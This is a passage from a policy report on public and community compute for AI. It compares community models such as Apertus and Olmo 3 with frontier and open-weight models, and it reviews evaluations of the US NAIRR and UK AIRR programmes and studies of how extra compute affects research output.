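| Marin 32B | 71.6 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 45.1 |
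| Qwen3.5 27B | 84.9 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B has the highest score in every column, with well under half as many parameters as Apertus. It was not a frontier model, so the gap to the best closed models is even larger.

Among the community models, more compute did not reliably bring higher scores. Olmo 3 used about a sixth as much training compute as Apertus 1.0 and beat it by 25 points on reasoning, mathematics and code. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, which helps to explain why it leads Olmo 3 on both multilingual measures. Its developers also trained the same model on two trillion more tokens, an increase of 13%, and raised its average for reasoning, mathematics and code by almost 16 points. The gain was presumably this large because they chose the added text with those subjects in mind.

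### Training compute against the largest runs

The next table compares the training compute of each community model with that of the largest run known at the time. Compute is estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the community models and for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters, 270 billion tokens) and PaLM (540 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens). The figure for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes reinforcement learning.

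| Model and date | Parameters × tokens | Training FLOP | Largest run of the time | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | 6 billion × 402 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | GPT-3, 3.2 × 10²³ | 22 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20.6 billion × 472 billion | 5.8 × 10²² | Megatron-Turing NLG, 8.6 × 10²³ | 15 |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion × 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 |
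| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 |
| Olmo 3 32B, November 2025 | 32 billion × 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 470 |
| EuroLLM-22B, December 2025 | 22 billion × 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10²³ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 950 |

For Apertus, the multiple is 5 × 10²⁶ divided by 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 79. The Swiss team's own FLOP count is slightly higher than the rule's and would make the multiple 74.

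Models built on public or donated compute came closest to the frontier in 2022. The compute used in public runs grew 16-fold in the 38 months from BLOOM to Apertus, or about 2.4-fold a year, while the largest company runs grew about 200-fold in the 39 months from PaLM to Grok 4, or fivefold a year. If company runs continued to grow at that rate, the largest in July 2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 350 times the total compute that has gone into Apertus 1.5.

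If Switzerland had shut out every other user and devoted its whole Alps supercomputer to training for 100 days, it could have performed about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That is nearly six times the compute used to train Apertus, but only one-fourteenth of that used to train Grok 4.

The catch-up formula can also turn a multiple in compute, R, into a delay, with the frontier's yearly growth in effective compute, G, in place of the follower's. If the follower uses its compute as well as the leaders do, the frontier was at the follower's present level

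lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

years ago. With the tenfold yearly growth that Korinek reported, the lag is 1.9 years for Apertus and 2.7 years for Olmo 3. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, has independently estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models at launch, as Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports.

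MMLU suggests a longer delay for Apertus, whose 61.8% is below the 69% that PaLM scored almost three and a half years earlier. Olmo 3 scored between PaLM and GPT-4, which reached 86% in March 2023, so it was between 2.7 and 3.6 years behind. These estimates are rough because the testers asked the questions in different ways. They suggest that Olmo 3 did about as well as the leading developers would have with the same compute, while Apertus did worse, at least on an exam in English.

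### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than any of these. Several groups measure the gap by how much earlier a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, because the tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

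Raschka also measures the gap on the day each model's weights became public. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. After that day, the gap grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Over a full cycle, then,

average gap = gap at release + half the time until the next better release

If no other open-weight model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro for 90 days, its gap to the frontier will grow from 64 days to 154, averaging 109 over that period. Headlines about a new open-weight release therefore appear when the gap is smallest.

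Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks in one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values that best fit all known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

This lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the frontier since January 2026. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 where the open-weight model scores 50%, a model 8 points more capable would score 69%. Another Epoch AI analysis, apparently older, found an average gap of three months and 7 points, so there is little sign that the gap is closing.

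Enthusiasm about a closing gap between open models and the frontier came largely from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On that index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a gap of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model around mid-2026. In June, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title, though he did not believe this forecast. When he repeated the calculation for 18 individual benchmarks, the average gap stayed just under five months, and much of the improvement had come in coding. On the predicted date, Raschka found a gap of 93 days on Artificial Analysis's other index.

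The gap also depends on what the tests measure and whether their questions are public. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber security in October, and that it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or because the questions leak into the training text, and the difference suggests that open-weight developers benefit more from this. Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models, which eventually all get nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with this by using different benchmarks for different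 periods.

In late 2026, the gap to the frontier is roughly three to five months on broad public measures and perhaps twice that on harder or hidden ones. These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap is longer by an unknown amount.

### The companies behind the leading open-weight models

The leading open-weight models in these measurements all come from companies: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax in China, and Meta and Amazon in the United States. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, of which only 23 were better than every earlier open model. Open-weight companies do well on the lag test, but public and community projects are years behind.

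These companies work at a scale that no public project has attempted. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Apertus. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. A university therefore needs a fair amount of compute to run such a model on its own machines, and supplying it is one practical use for a public programme.

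Public and community groups also build on company models. The Allen Institute published its full method for training DR Tulu, a web research agent. But *Project Greenhouse* does not classify DR Tulu as fully open, because it started from an open-weight model whose training data and methods are only partly known.

The supply is less secure than one would think from the downloads. US export rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but the companies could still rent those chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, operators have needed a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026)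 reported that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases if it loses this access completely, twice as long as now. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the damage.

If Moonshot is right, the averaging formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose its major models come out every six months and are three months behind the frontier on release. The gap then averages six months and reaches nine just before the next release. With a year between releases, it would average nine months and reach fifteen, even if each new model were still three months behind on release. Other companies might release models in the interval, but the other Chinese developers face the same rule.

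People who have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep it, but they may not get its successor, because the company could lose its chips or decide to sell the next model instead of giving it away. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that closed models will in any case keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, leaving open ones in "perpetual catch-up". A group whose research or public service needs new open-weight models therefore depends on a few companies and, at present, on the US government's licensing decisions. A country with a machine like Alps could train its own models if the supply stopped, but they would be much weaker than the ones it could no longer get.

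### Published data, training records and neglected languages

Capability was not the main aim of most of these projects. The Apertus team published its weights, code, versions from different stages of training and scripts for rebuilding its data. It excluded websites that had blocked AI companies' crawlers by January 2025, including their pages in older collections. During training, it left some tokens out of the error calculation to prevent the model from memorizing long passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this worked even for texts the model had seen 128 times.

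Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Ibrahim that such restrictions hurt performance, but the effect may be small. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without data from the blocked websites and found almost no difference in general knowledge, though leaving out major publishers reduced performance in specialised areas such as biomedicine. If the same holds for large models, complying with the blocks explains little of the performance gap between Apertus and Qwen3.5.

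Full training records let scientists answer questions that they can't answer from the finished weights alone. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examines how closely a model's internal activity matches activity in human brains as the model learns. The study uses Olmo 2, a good model with many saved versions, and compares ten of them, from after the first billion training tokens to about 4 trillion. It checks the results on Pythia, an older set of models from EleutherAI. The study could not have used a closed model, or almost any company's open-weight model, because it needed versions saved during training.

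Olmicro extends this to newer designs, with 1,707 saved stages across its five sizes. The sizes share one training method, so a researcher can test an idea on the small models with less compute and estimate what it would do on a larger one. A line the institute fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. The smallest model takes about a day to train on eight chips, which a modest public grant could easily cover. The saved stages also help people who audit AI systems.

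The evidence on languages is more mixed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on text in 1,811 languages, about ten times as many as the broadest earlier models, including BLOOM and Alibaba's Qwen3. On everyday multilingual tasks, Apertus scores within about a point of Qwen3.5 and well above Olmo 3. But on exam questions in many languages, Qwen3.5 scores 19 points higher than Apertus. Apparently, Qwen3.5 contains more knowledge and can use it in any language it handles well. Apertus's advantage probably lies in languages that these benchmarks barely cover, such as Romansh, which about 0.5% of Swiss people speak and large companies have little reason to serve.

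Some users have found Apertus good enough for such work. Ibrahim reports that the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and does not want to send them to an outside company. AI Singapore has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, and EPFL has used it in a system for building medical models. The Apertus team knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested the model for answering citizens' questions but has not yet used it for a client, because too many of its answers went beyond what the sources supported. The model's four million downloads are harder to interpret, since a download may be for a national service or a brief trial.

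### Missing failures and missing alternatives

Every model described here was finished. Projects that fail to produce a model rarely publish technical reports, so we cannot tell from these cases how often public or donated compute leads to a useful model. The developers also ran many of the tests themselves. Xu and colleagues deserve some trust because they published many tables in which a rival does better, but they still chose the benchmarks and the competitors.

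It is even harder to know what would have happened without the compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) offers testimony that the opening of Alps triggered the decision to build Apertus, because the machine made it possible to test whether public infrastructure could handle work of this size. Another owner was unlikely to offer BLOOM, a volunteer project, a million chip-hours. But Olmo 3 shows that a well-funded non-profit can produce a fully open model without a public machine, since Ai2 trained it before the cluster that NSF and Nvidia are paying for had opened.

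These cases also don't isolate the effect of compute. Olmo 3 and Apertus differ in chips, data, languages, staff and aims, and the one with less compute did better on most English tests. Apertus also used Swiss chip-hours that could have gone to other projects. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how much of the country's public compute one model should take. The main run used 6 million hours, enough for 120 projects at 50,000 hours each, the smallest award under the British call, though nobody knows what those projects would have found.

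## Evaluations of public compute programmes and surveys of researchers

Programme managers divide most public compute among hundreds of projects rather than devoting it to one large model. They then count the projects, the users and the resulting products. Economists have also begun to estimate how much research depends on public compute.

### The US National AI Research Resource

NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers free access to chips, data sets, software and commercial AI models. NSF reports that it has supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years.

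*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply for compute from the pilot. People at US universities and non-profits can apply if their project involves AI, and so can some companies. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, which can be up to three pages long. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines and may change the amount of compute. Applicants hear within three months, and successful applicants wait another one to three weeks for an account. They must use the compute within a year and make their results public. Applicants with short trial projects can use a newer route and hear in two weeks.

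The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on a request, but the supply is small. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that projects could use the early pilot's roughly 5,000 H100 equivalents for about 3.3 million hours in total. Some of those hours were on single chips and others on whole machines with several chips. CSET put the total at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding 750,000 hours for which it did not know the machine. This total is about half the compute used to train Apertus. CSET thought it was probably enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

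By April 2025 NSF had approved 350 projects. Split equally, the 3.3 million hours would have given each about 9,400, roughly half of what the Pluralis-8B run would take in a data centre. Actual awards vary widely. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported that the largest came from collaborations with industry and the Department of Energy, and suggested that researchers might have to apply in groups for the very largest projects.

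The supply has since changed. The federally funded machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 include hundreds of older chips and 1,360 of the H100 generation, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI has. NSF also gives time on some of these machines to scientists outside NAIRR. Donors provide additional compute. Voltage Park, the cloud company that published *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, promised a million H100 hours, which would cost $1.5 million to $3 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. By comparison, Ai2 needed 1.4 million hours to train Olmo 3.

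Antypas counted more than 600 requests against the 350 approved projects, so fewer than 60% had succeeded by then, though reviewers may not have finished with the rest. This ratio counts a request for 100 hours the same as one for a million. A better measure is the share of requested computing time that was awarded, which Canada publishes. In its 2025 competition for time on national machines, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded 84% of the ordinary processor time that researchers requested but only 31% of the time on graphics chips, the kind that AI mostly needs.

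Requests overstate need, however, because applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied XSEDE, an older NSF programme that shared out supercomputers for all sciences. Its applicants requested 61.5 million units of computing time on average. Expert reviewers, who did not know how much was available, thought the projects needed 41.7 million, or 68% of that. If Canadian applicants exaggerate to the same degree, they still got less than half of the graphics-chip time they needed:

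0.31 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.46

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will operate a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate suppliers. The award does not fund new chips, but it may still raise the programme's output because 20% of the resources partners had offered were not in use in April 2025.

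NSF's published evidence on the pilot's results is mainly counts and examples. One team used the pilot to study how to remove backdoors from AI models, and another used it to locate wildfires and track their smoke with groups of drones. The economists Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, thank the pilot for computing services from the chip companies SambaNova and Groq. NSF says that much of this work "may have been difficult or impossible" without the pilot, but does not estimate how much. Antypas said a full NAIRR would need both short-term and long-term assessments.

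### The UK AI Research Resource

Britain spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which consisted of the supercomputers Isambard-AI and Dawn. Use is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms, and the government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030, as Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament in February 2026. Some access routes are narrow. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university and public research groups to propose short projects in fundamental AI, biology, materials and defence. The call ran from 30 June to 7 July, so only groups with a project nearly ready could apply.

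In November 2026 the government published a baseline evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, covering the construction of the two machines and their first period of operation. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes its findings. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government building projects. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

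The first of those survey results is weak evidence. The compute was free, so users needed only to find it worth the trouble of applying, and the survey of users missed people who gave up on the application. The two-fifths figure is more informative, but "innovations, products or services" can cover anything from a commercial drug-discovery tool to a new data set. Users also judged for themselves what the machine had caused. Without it, some would have found another computer, finished later or built a smaller version. To estimate the programme's effect, the evaluators would need to know what share of similar teams without access produced something new. If that share were 30%, for example, the programme would account for only ten of the 40 percentage points.

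A baseline evaluation comes too early to settle this question. It records the starting point so that later evaluators can measure change. Isambard-AI had been in full service only since the summer of 2025, and a research project often takes longer than that to be published, let alone to lead to a product on the market.

A companion report puts the return on Britain's investments in AI compute at £6 for every £1 of public money. Most of that return must lie in the future, so the figure depends on assumptions about what users will achieve. A company that expected to earn £6 from £1 of compute would normally pay to rent it. A return that high therefore makes sense only if most of the benefit goes to people other than the user, as with published research, or if start-ups can't raise the money to rent.

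Salmon reports that capacity was sufficient for demand in the period studied, but the evaluators saw the first signs of a shortage as the government began to allocate time through Sovereign AI, its venture fund for AI start-ups. The machines are also ageing. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the Top500 ranking in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The government's page on the *AI Research Resource* now lists a newer machine, Zenith, as the Cambridge part of the programme. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reports that in June the AI minister announced funding for compute for open-source developers, which adds another group of users seeking time.

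The government also asked the consultancy Technopolis to forecast demand. Technopolis put current British demand at 33–40 billion H100 hours a year and expected 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. These figures are hard to reconcile. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 33 billion hours would keep about 3.8 million H100s busy day and night, more than twice OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours. All of Isambard-AI's chips together can supply

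5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 48 million hours a year

which is about a hundredth of that. Perhaps the billions of hours include compute that people would like to have but don't, or perhaps the 15% is a share of survey answers and not of hours. Technopolis itself warned that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines.

The forecast growth rate may be more useful than the totals. Demand is forecast to grow 28- to 33-fold in about five years, from 33–40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion, while the government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold. If national programmes as a whole grew twentyfold and demand grew as forecast, their share would fall from 15% to about 10%. Researchers would then get more compute every year but depend more on other sources than they do now.

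### Europe, California and India

The European Union's 19 "AI factories" offer start-ups and researchers technical help and time on the Union's jointly owned supercomputers. Some use machines already running, such as MareNostrum 5, while others depend on new machines or upgrades. The Union also plans seven much larger "gigafactories", which public bodies and companies would fund jointly. The European Commission originally described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced chips. Seven sites of that size, with chips equal to H100s, would have about 40% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The gigafactories are still at the planning stage, so there are no results to evaluate, and their public benefit will depend on how much of the capacity the companies sell at market prices.

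California is still planning its public computing cluster, CalCompute. SB 53, a 2025 state law, set up a group to design the cluster, which the University of California might host. The group must report to the legislature by January 2027, and building the cluster would require a separate funding decision.

India already has a large working programme. Its subsidised price of 65 rupees an hour is roughly 70 US cents, less than half the lowest rental price assumed earlier for an H100. The low price widens access but makes the number of approved hours a poor measure of benefit, since some users would have paid more and others would not have used the compute at full price. Private companies own the chips, so India would have to continue paying to retain the compute.

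### Dependence on the suppliers

In 2021, when NAIRR was still a proposal, the research organisations AI Now and Data & Society warned that it could entrench the companies it was meant to counterbalance. Davies and Vipra raised similar concerns about public compute in 2025. The concern is that the government would buy cloud time or chips from the dominant firms, researchers would learn to work with those firms' tools, and the firms would gain influence over what researchers study. The usual reply is that the state can own machines and attach conditions to their use.

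NAIRR relies heavily on companies, mainly as donors. Antypas counted 266 grants of access to government agencies' resources and 172 to industry's by March 2025, so industry supplied about two in five, though some projects got both. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer access to their models. Companies can stop donating, and in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues appeared to list the clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", leaving Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park as active cloud providers.

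Every supplier also has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. Some companies offer "deep partnerships", in which they work closely with selected researchers and set many of the terms. A team that wants to test a company's claims might not want the company to see its plans. Applicants can have their proposals hidden from outside partners if they ask only for government-funded machines, but they then give up the industry resources, which include some of the largest awards.

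The British programme is less exposed because the state paid for its machines, so no donor can withdraw them, and they do not run in the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Little of its money goes to cloud companies. A separate scheme of cloud credits for about 20 small companies is worth at most £8 million, about 3% of what the first stage of AIRR cost. But AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia are all official partners, and Isambard-AI, by far the larger of the first two machines, uses Nvidia's chips. Public ownership protects users if a supplier changes its mind after the sale, but the government must still buy the next machine from the same few companies, and a twentyfold expansion will need many more chips. Including Intel and AMD reduces the dependence on Nvidia a little, but requires researchers to adapt their software to different chips.

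The sums are too small for either programme to strengthen the large firms much through sales. The whole first stage of AIRR cost less than 1% of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, and NAIRR's donors receive no payment. Influence over research is the more plausible danger. A student who learns on one company's cloud may choose it again at work, and researchers who hope for another donation may avoid embarrassing the donor. An evaluation could measure both effects, for example by tracking which suppliers former users pay after their free computing time runs out, or by comparing the topics of industry-supported and agency-supported projects. NAIRR's counts and the British survey results measure neither effect. They also don't measure market concentration, so even excellent results would not show that a programme had shifted the balance between the large firms and everyone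 else.

### What researchers say and what they publish

In 2020, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed gave the worry about academic compute its best-known name, the "compute divide". In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020), they reported that companies had increased their presence in AI research by publishing alone and by working mainly with elite universities, and that universities ranked between 201st and 500th in the world had lost ground as a result. To estimate the effect of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, they used a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of unaffected cases that matches the affected one before the change and is used to estimate what would have happened without it. The method supports the claim that the rise of deep learning caused the divergence. The evidence that compute was the reason is less direct. It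 comes from their analysis of the papers' text, and rich universities also had more data and better-paid staff, which could also explain the divergence.

Many researchers do not name compute as their main problem. CSET surveyed AI researchers (more than 500, according to the published version, *Resource Democratization*, 2024) about what limits their work. More of them cited talent than compute, both as a factor in a project's success and as a reason not to pursue one. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Academics spent less money on compute than people in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware, and the two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing in future.

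These answers support Lockwood's view that staff are scarcer than machines, but people choose projects to fit the compute they have. A professor with eight chips may never consider pre-training a large model, and so never reject the idea for lack of compute. The survey is also several years old, and the largest training runs have become much larger since.

In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their hardware and measured how fast it could train existing models. EleutherAI had trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four chips with well-tuned software could do it in 18 days, using 72 chip-days instead of 192. For models of this size, better software and longer training times can replace much of the need for public compute. Apertus is too large for this approach, since training it on four such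 chips would have taken about 170 years.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao et al., 2025) analysed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 authors. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of chips and more strongly with total computing speed. Companies dominated the top of the range, but some groups with little compute also wrote highly cited papers.

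Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, carried out a larger study of 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of chips from each paper and checked its accuracy against 400 papers that people had read. For each paper they then calculated

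capability = number of chips × peak speed of one chip

using the largest set of chips the paper mentions. The median rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the speed of four Nvidia A100s. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, far slower than the fivefold growth of the largest company training runs. Even in 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a number of chips used nine or more.

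Chip capability was much more unevenly distributed among papers than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most chip capability had 84–90% of the total, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. After adjusting for topic, year and other differences, Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in chip capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. Adding chip capability to their statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank.

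These findings do not show that giving academics more chips would achieve little. Capability here means the speed of the chips, not the total computation, so a paper that used four chips for an hour counts the same as one that used them for a year. Errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of chips, and those that did may differ from the rest. More importantly, the sample leaves out projects that teams could not start or finish for lack of compute. Compute could determine which studies people can carry out and still have little to do with which finished studies others cite.

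### Estimating the effect of extra compute

To find out what extra compute causes, a researcher needs teams with similar projects that received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their quality. Boudou and McKeon found such a case in XSEDE, which cost NSF $257 million between 2009 and 2022. Allocation took three steps:

1. A team requested computing time for its project.
2. Expert reviewers recommended the amount the project needed, without knowing the total supply or what else people had requested.
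3. Because total demand exceeded supply, a formula cut the recommendations. It took account only of the recommended amount and the share of the project's funding that came from NSF.

Suppose two teams each need a million hours. One applies in a quiet quarter and gets 950,000, while the other applies in a busy quarter and gets 850,000. The difference comes from other people's requests and has nothing to do with either team's talent. Boudou and McKeon used this to compare 711 projects that started between 2015 and 2022. In simplified form, they estimated

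ln(papers) = β × (allocated ÷ recommended) + controls

The analysis controlled for the amount recommended, NSF's share of the funding, the field and the starting year. Receiving ten percentage points more of the recommended allocation led to about 15% more papers, or about one extra paper for the average project, which produced 6.4. The extra compute also led researchers to study newer and less popular topics and made their projects broader. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in journals of the same quality, which suggests that the work was good but had a smaller audience.

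This is the best available estimate for programmes like NAIRR, though its exact size is doubtful. The average project received 90% of its recommendation, so ten more percentage points is about 11% more compute, which makes a 15% increase in papers surprising. One possible reason is that the last part of an allocation lets a team complete a set of simulations. Another is that Boudou and McKeon could count only papers whose authors thanked XSEDE or reported them to it, and a team that got most of what it needed may have been more willing to give credit. They also left out 230 projects with no credited papers. The projects came from every science, most often materials research, so the result may not apply to AI, where one large run can matter more than many small ones.

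Aldighieri and Malpassi went back to the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities often got theirs years apart, partly because the machines were so expensive. New York University had a UNIVAC I in 1952, but the University of Chicago had to wait until 1958, when the manufacturer donated one. Some fields also had more use for a computer than others, which Aldighieri and Malpassi measured by how often papers from the early 1940s mentioned manual or mechanical calculation. They combined the two differences:

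effect = (growth in calculation-heavy fields − growth in other fields, at universities with a computer) − (the same difference at universities still waiting for one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that output at universities with a computer grew by 40% in calculation-heavy fields and 20% in others, while at universities still waiting for one it grew by 25% and 20%. The gap between fields is 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second, so the estimated effect is 15 points. Subtracting growth in the other fields removes the effect of anything that made a whole university grow, such as a new president or a larger budget. The comparison with waiting universities also removes the effect of anything that made calculation-heavy fields grow everywhere.

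Ten years after a computer arrived, output in the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences was about 15% higher, relative to other parts, than it would have been without the computer. In the social sciences it was 10% higher. Citations per paper also rose, by about 22% in the physical sciences and 32% in the social sciences. Aldighieri and Malpassi think scientists knew in principle how to solve many problems but could not do the calculations. Weather forecasting is their clearest example. Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather numerically in 1922, but nobody made the method practical until 1950, with an electronic computer.

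Extra compute thus raised citations per paper in the 1950s and 1960s but lowered them in XSEDE. This is probably because a university's first computer let researchers work on important problems that had been out of reach for decades, while an XSEDE team already had most of the computer time it needed and used the extra for more adventurous work. Much of NAIRR resembles XSEDE, because most American researchers already have some access to chips. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) does, however, describe a pronounced gap between university machines and those of the national laboratories and large technology companies. A grant of a million hours for pre-training may be closer to a first computer, since few universities could otherwise attempt such a run.

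Britain could soon produce an estimate for AI. Its open access call uses a partly random draw to choose among strong applications, so the applicants who lose the draw are a natural comparison group for those who win. With 8 million hours of compute available and a minimum award of 50,000, the call can have at most 160 winners. If another 160 applicants lost the draw, and about a third of each group would have created a new product without an award, an evaluator could distinguish the programme's effect from chance only if the programme raised that share by more than about ten percentage points.

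## Whether open community models reduce scrutiny of large developers

Supporters of public and community compute hope it will help outsiders examine the large developers. Some critics of open AI fear the opposite: that open models shield the largest firms from regulators, courts and researchers. This could happen in four ways:

1. Firms cite open models when they argue against regulation.
2. Non-profits collect data that a firm could not safely collect itself.
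3. Courts and competition authorities go easier on a dominant firm because open rivals exist.
4. Researchers study the models they can open up instead of the ones most people use.

Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models from companies such as Meta, which benefit directly if a law exempts open models. Community models like BLOOM and Apertus can help a large firm only indirectly, for instance by making such an exemption look fair.

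### Openness as an argument against regulation

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), published in revised form in *Nature* in 2024, made the best-known case that companies use openness to fend off regulators. "Open" has no agreed meaning in AI, so a company can call a model open while keeping its training data secret. Legislators may then credit the model with the advantages of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and change, and the company can present a rule for AI developers as a threat to openness. Widder and colleagues found that powerful companies were using this kind of marketing to strengthen their position as interest in regulation grew.

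They did not accuse community developers of bad faith, though they argued that companies profit from those developers' unpaid work. They also accepted that the most open systems allow some auditing. Their evidence comes from the history of open source and the public debate about AI, so it can show how companies argued but not whether those arguments weakened any law.

The European Union's AI Act is a better test because it actually exempts some open-source AI. The Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they serve a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, or fall under its bans or its rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, including language models, must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that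 build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements.

As DataEthics.eu points out, even this exception does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, training Apertus 1.5 on about 17 trillion tokens in all took

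6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

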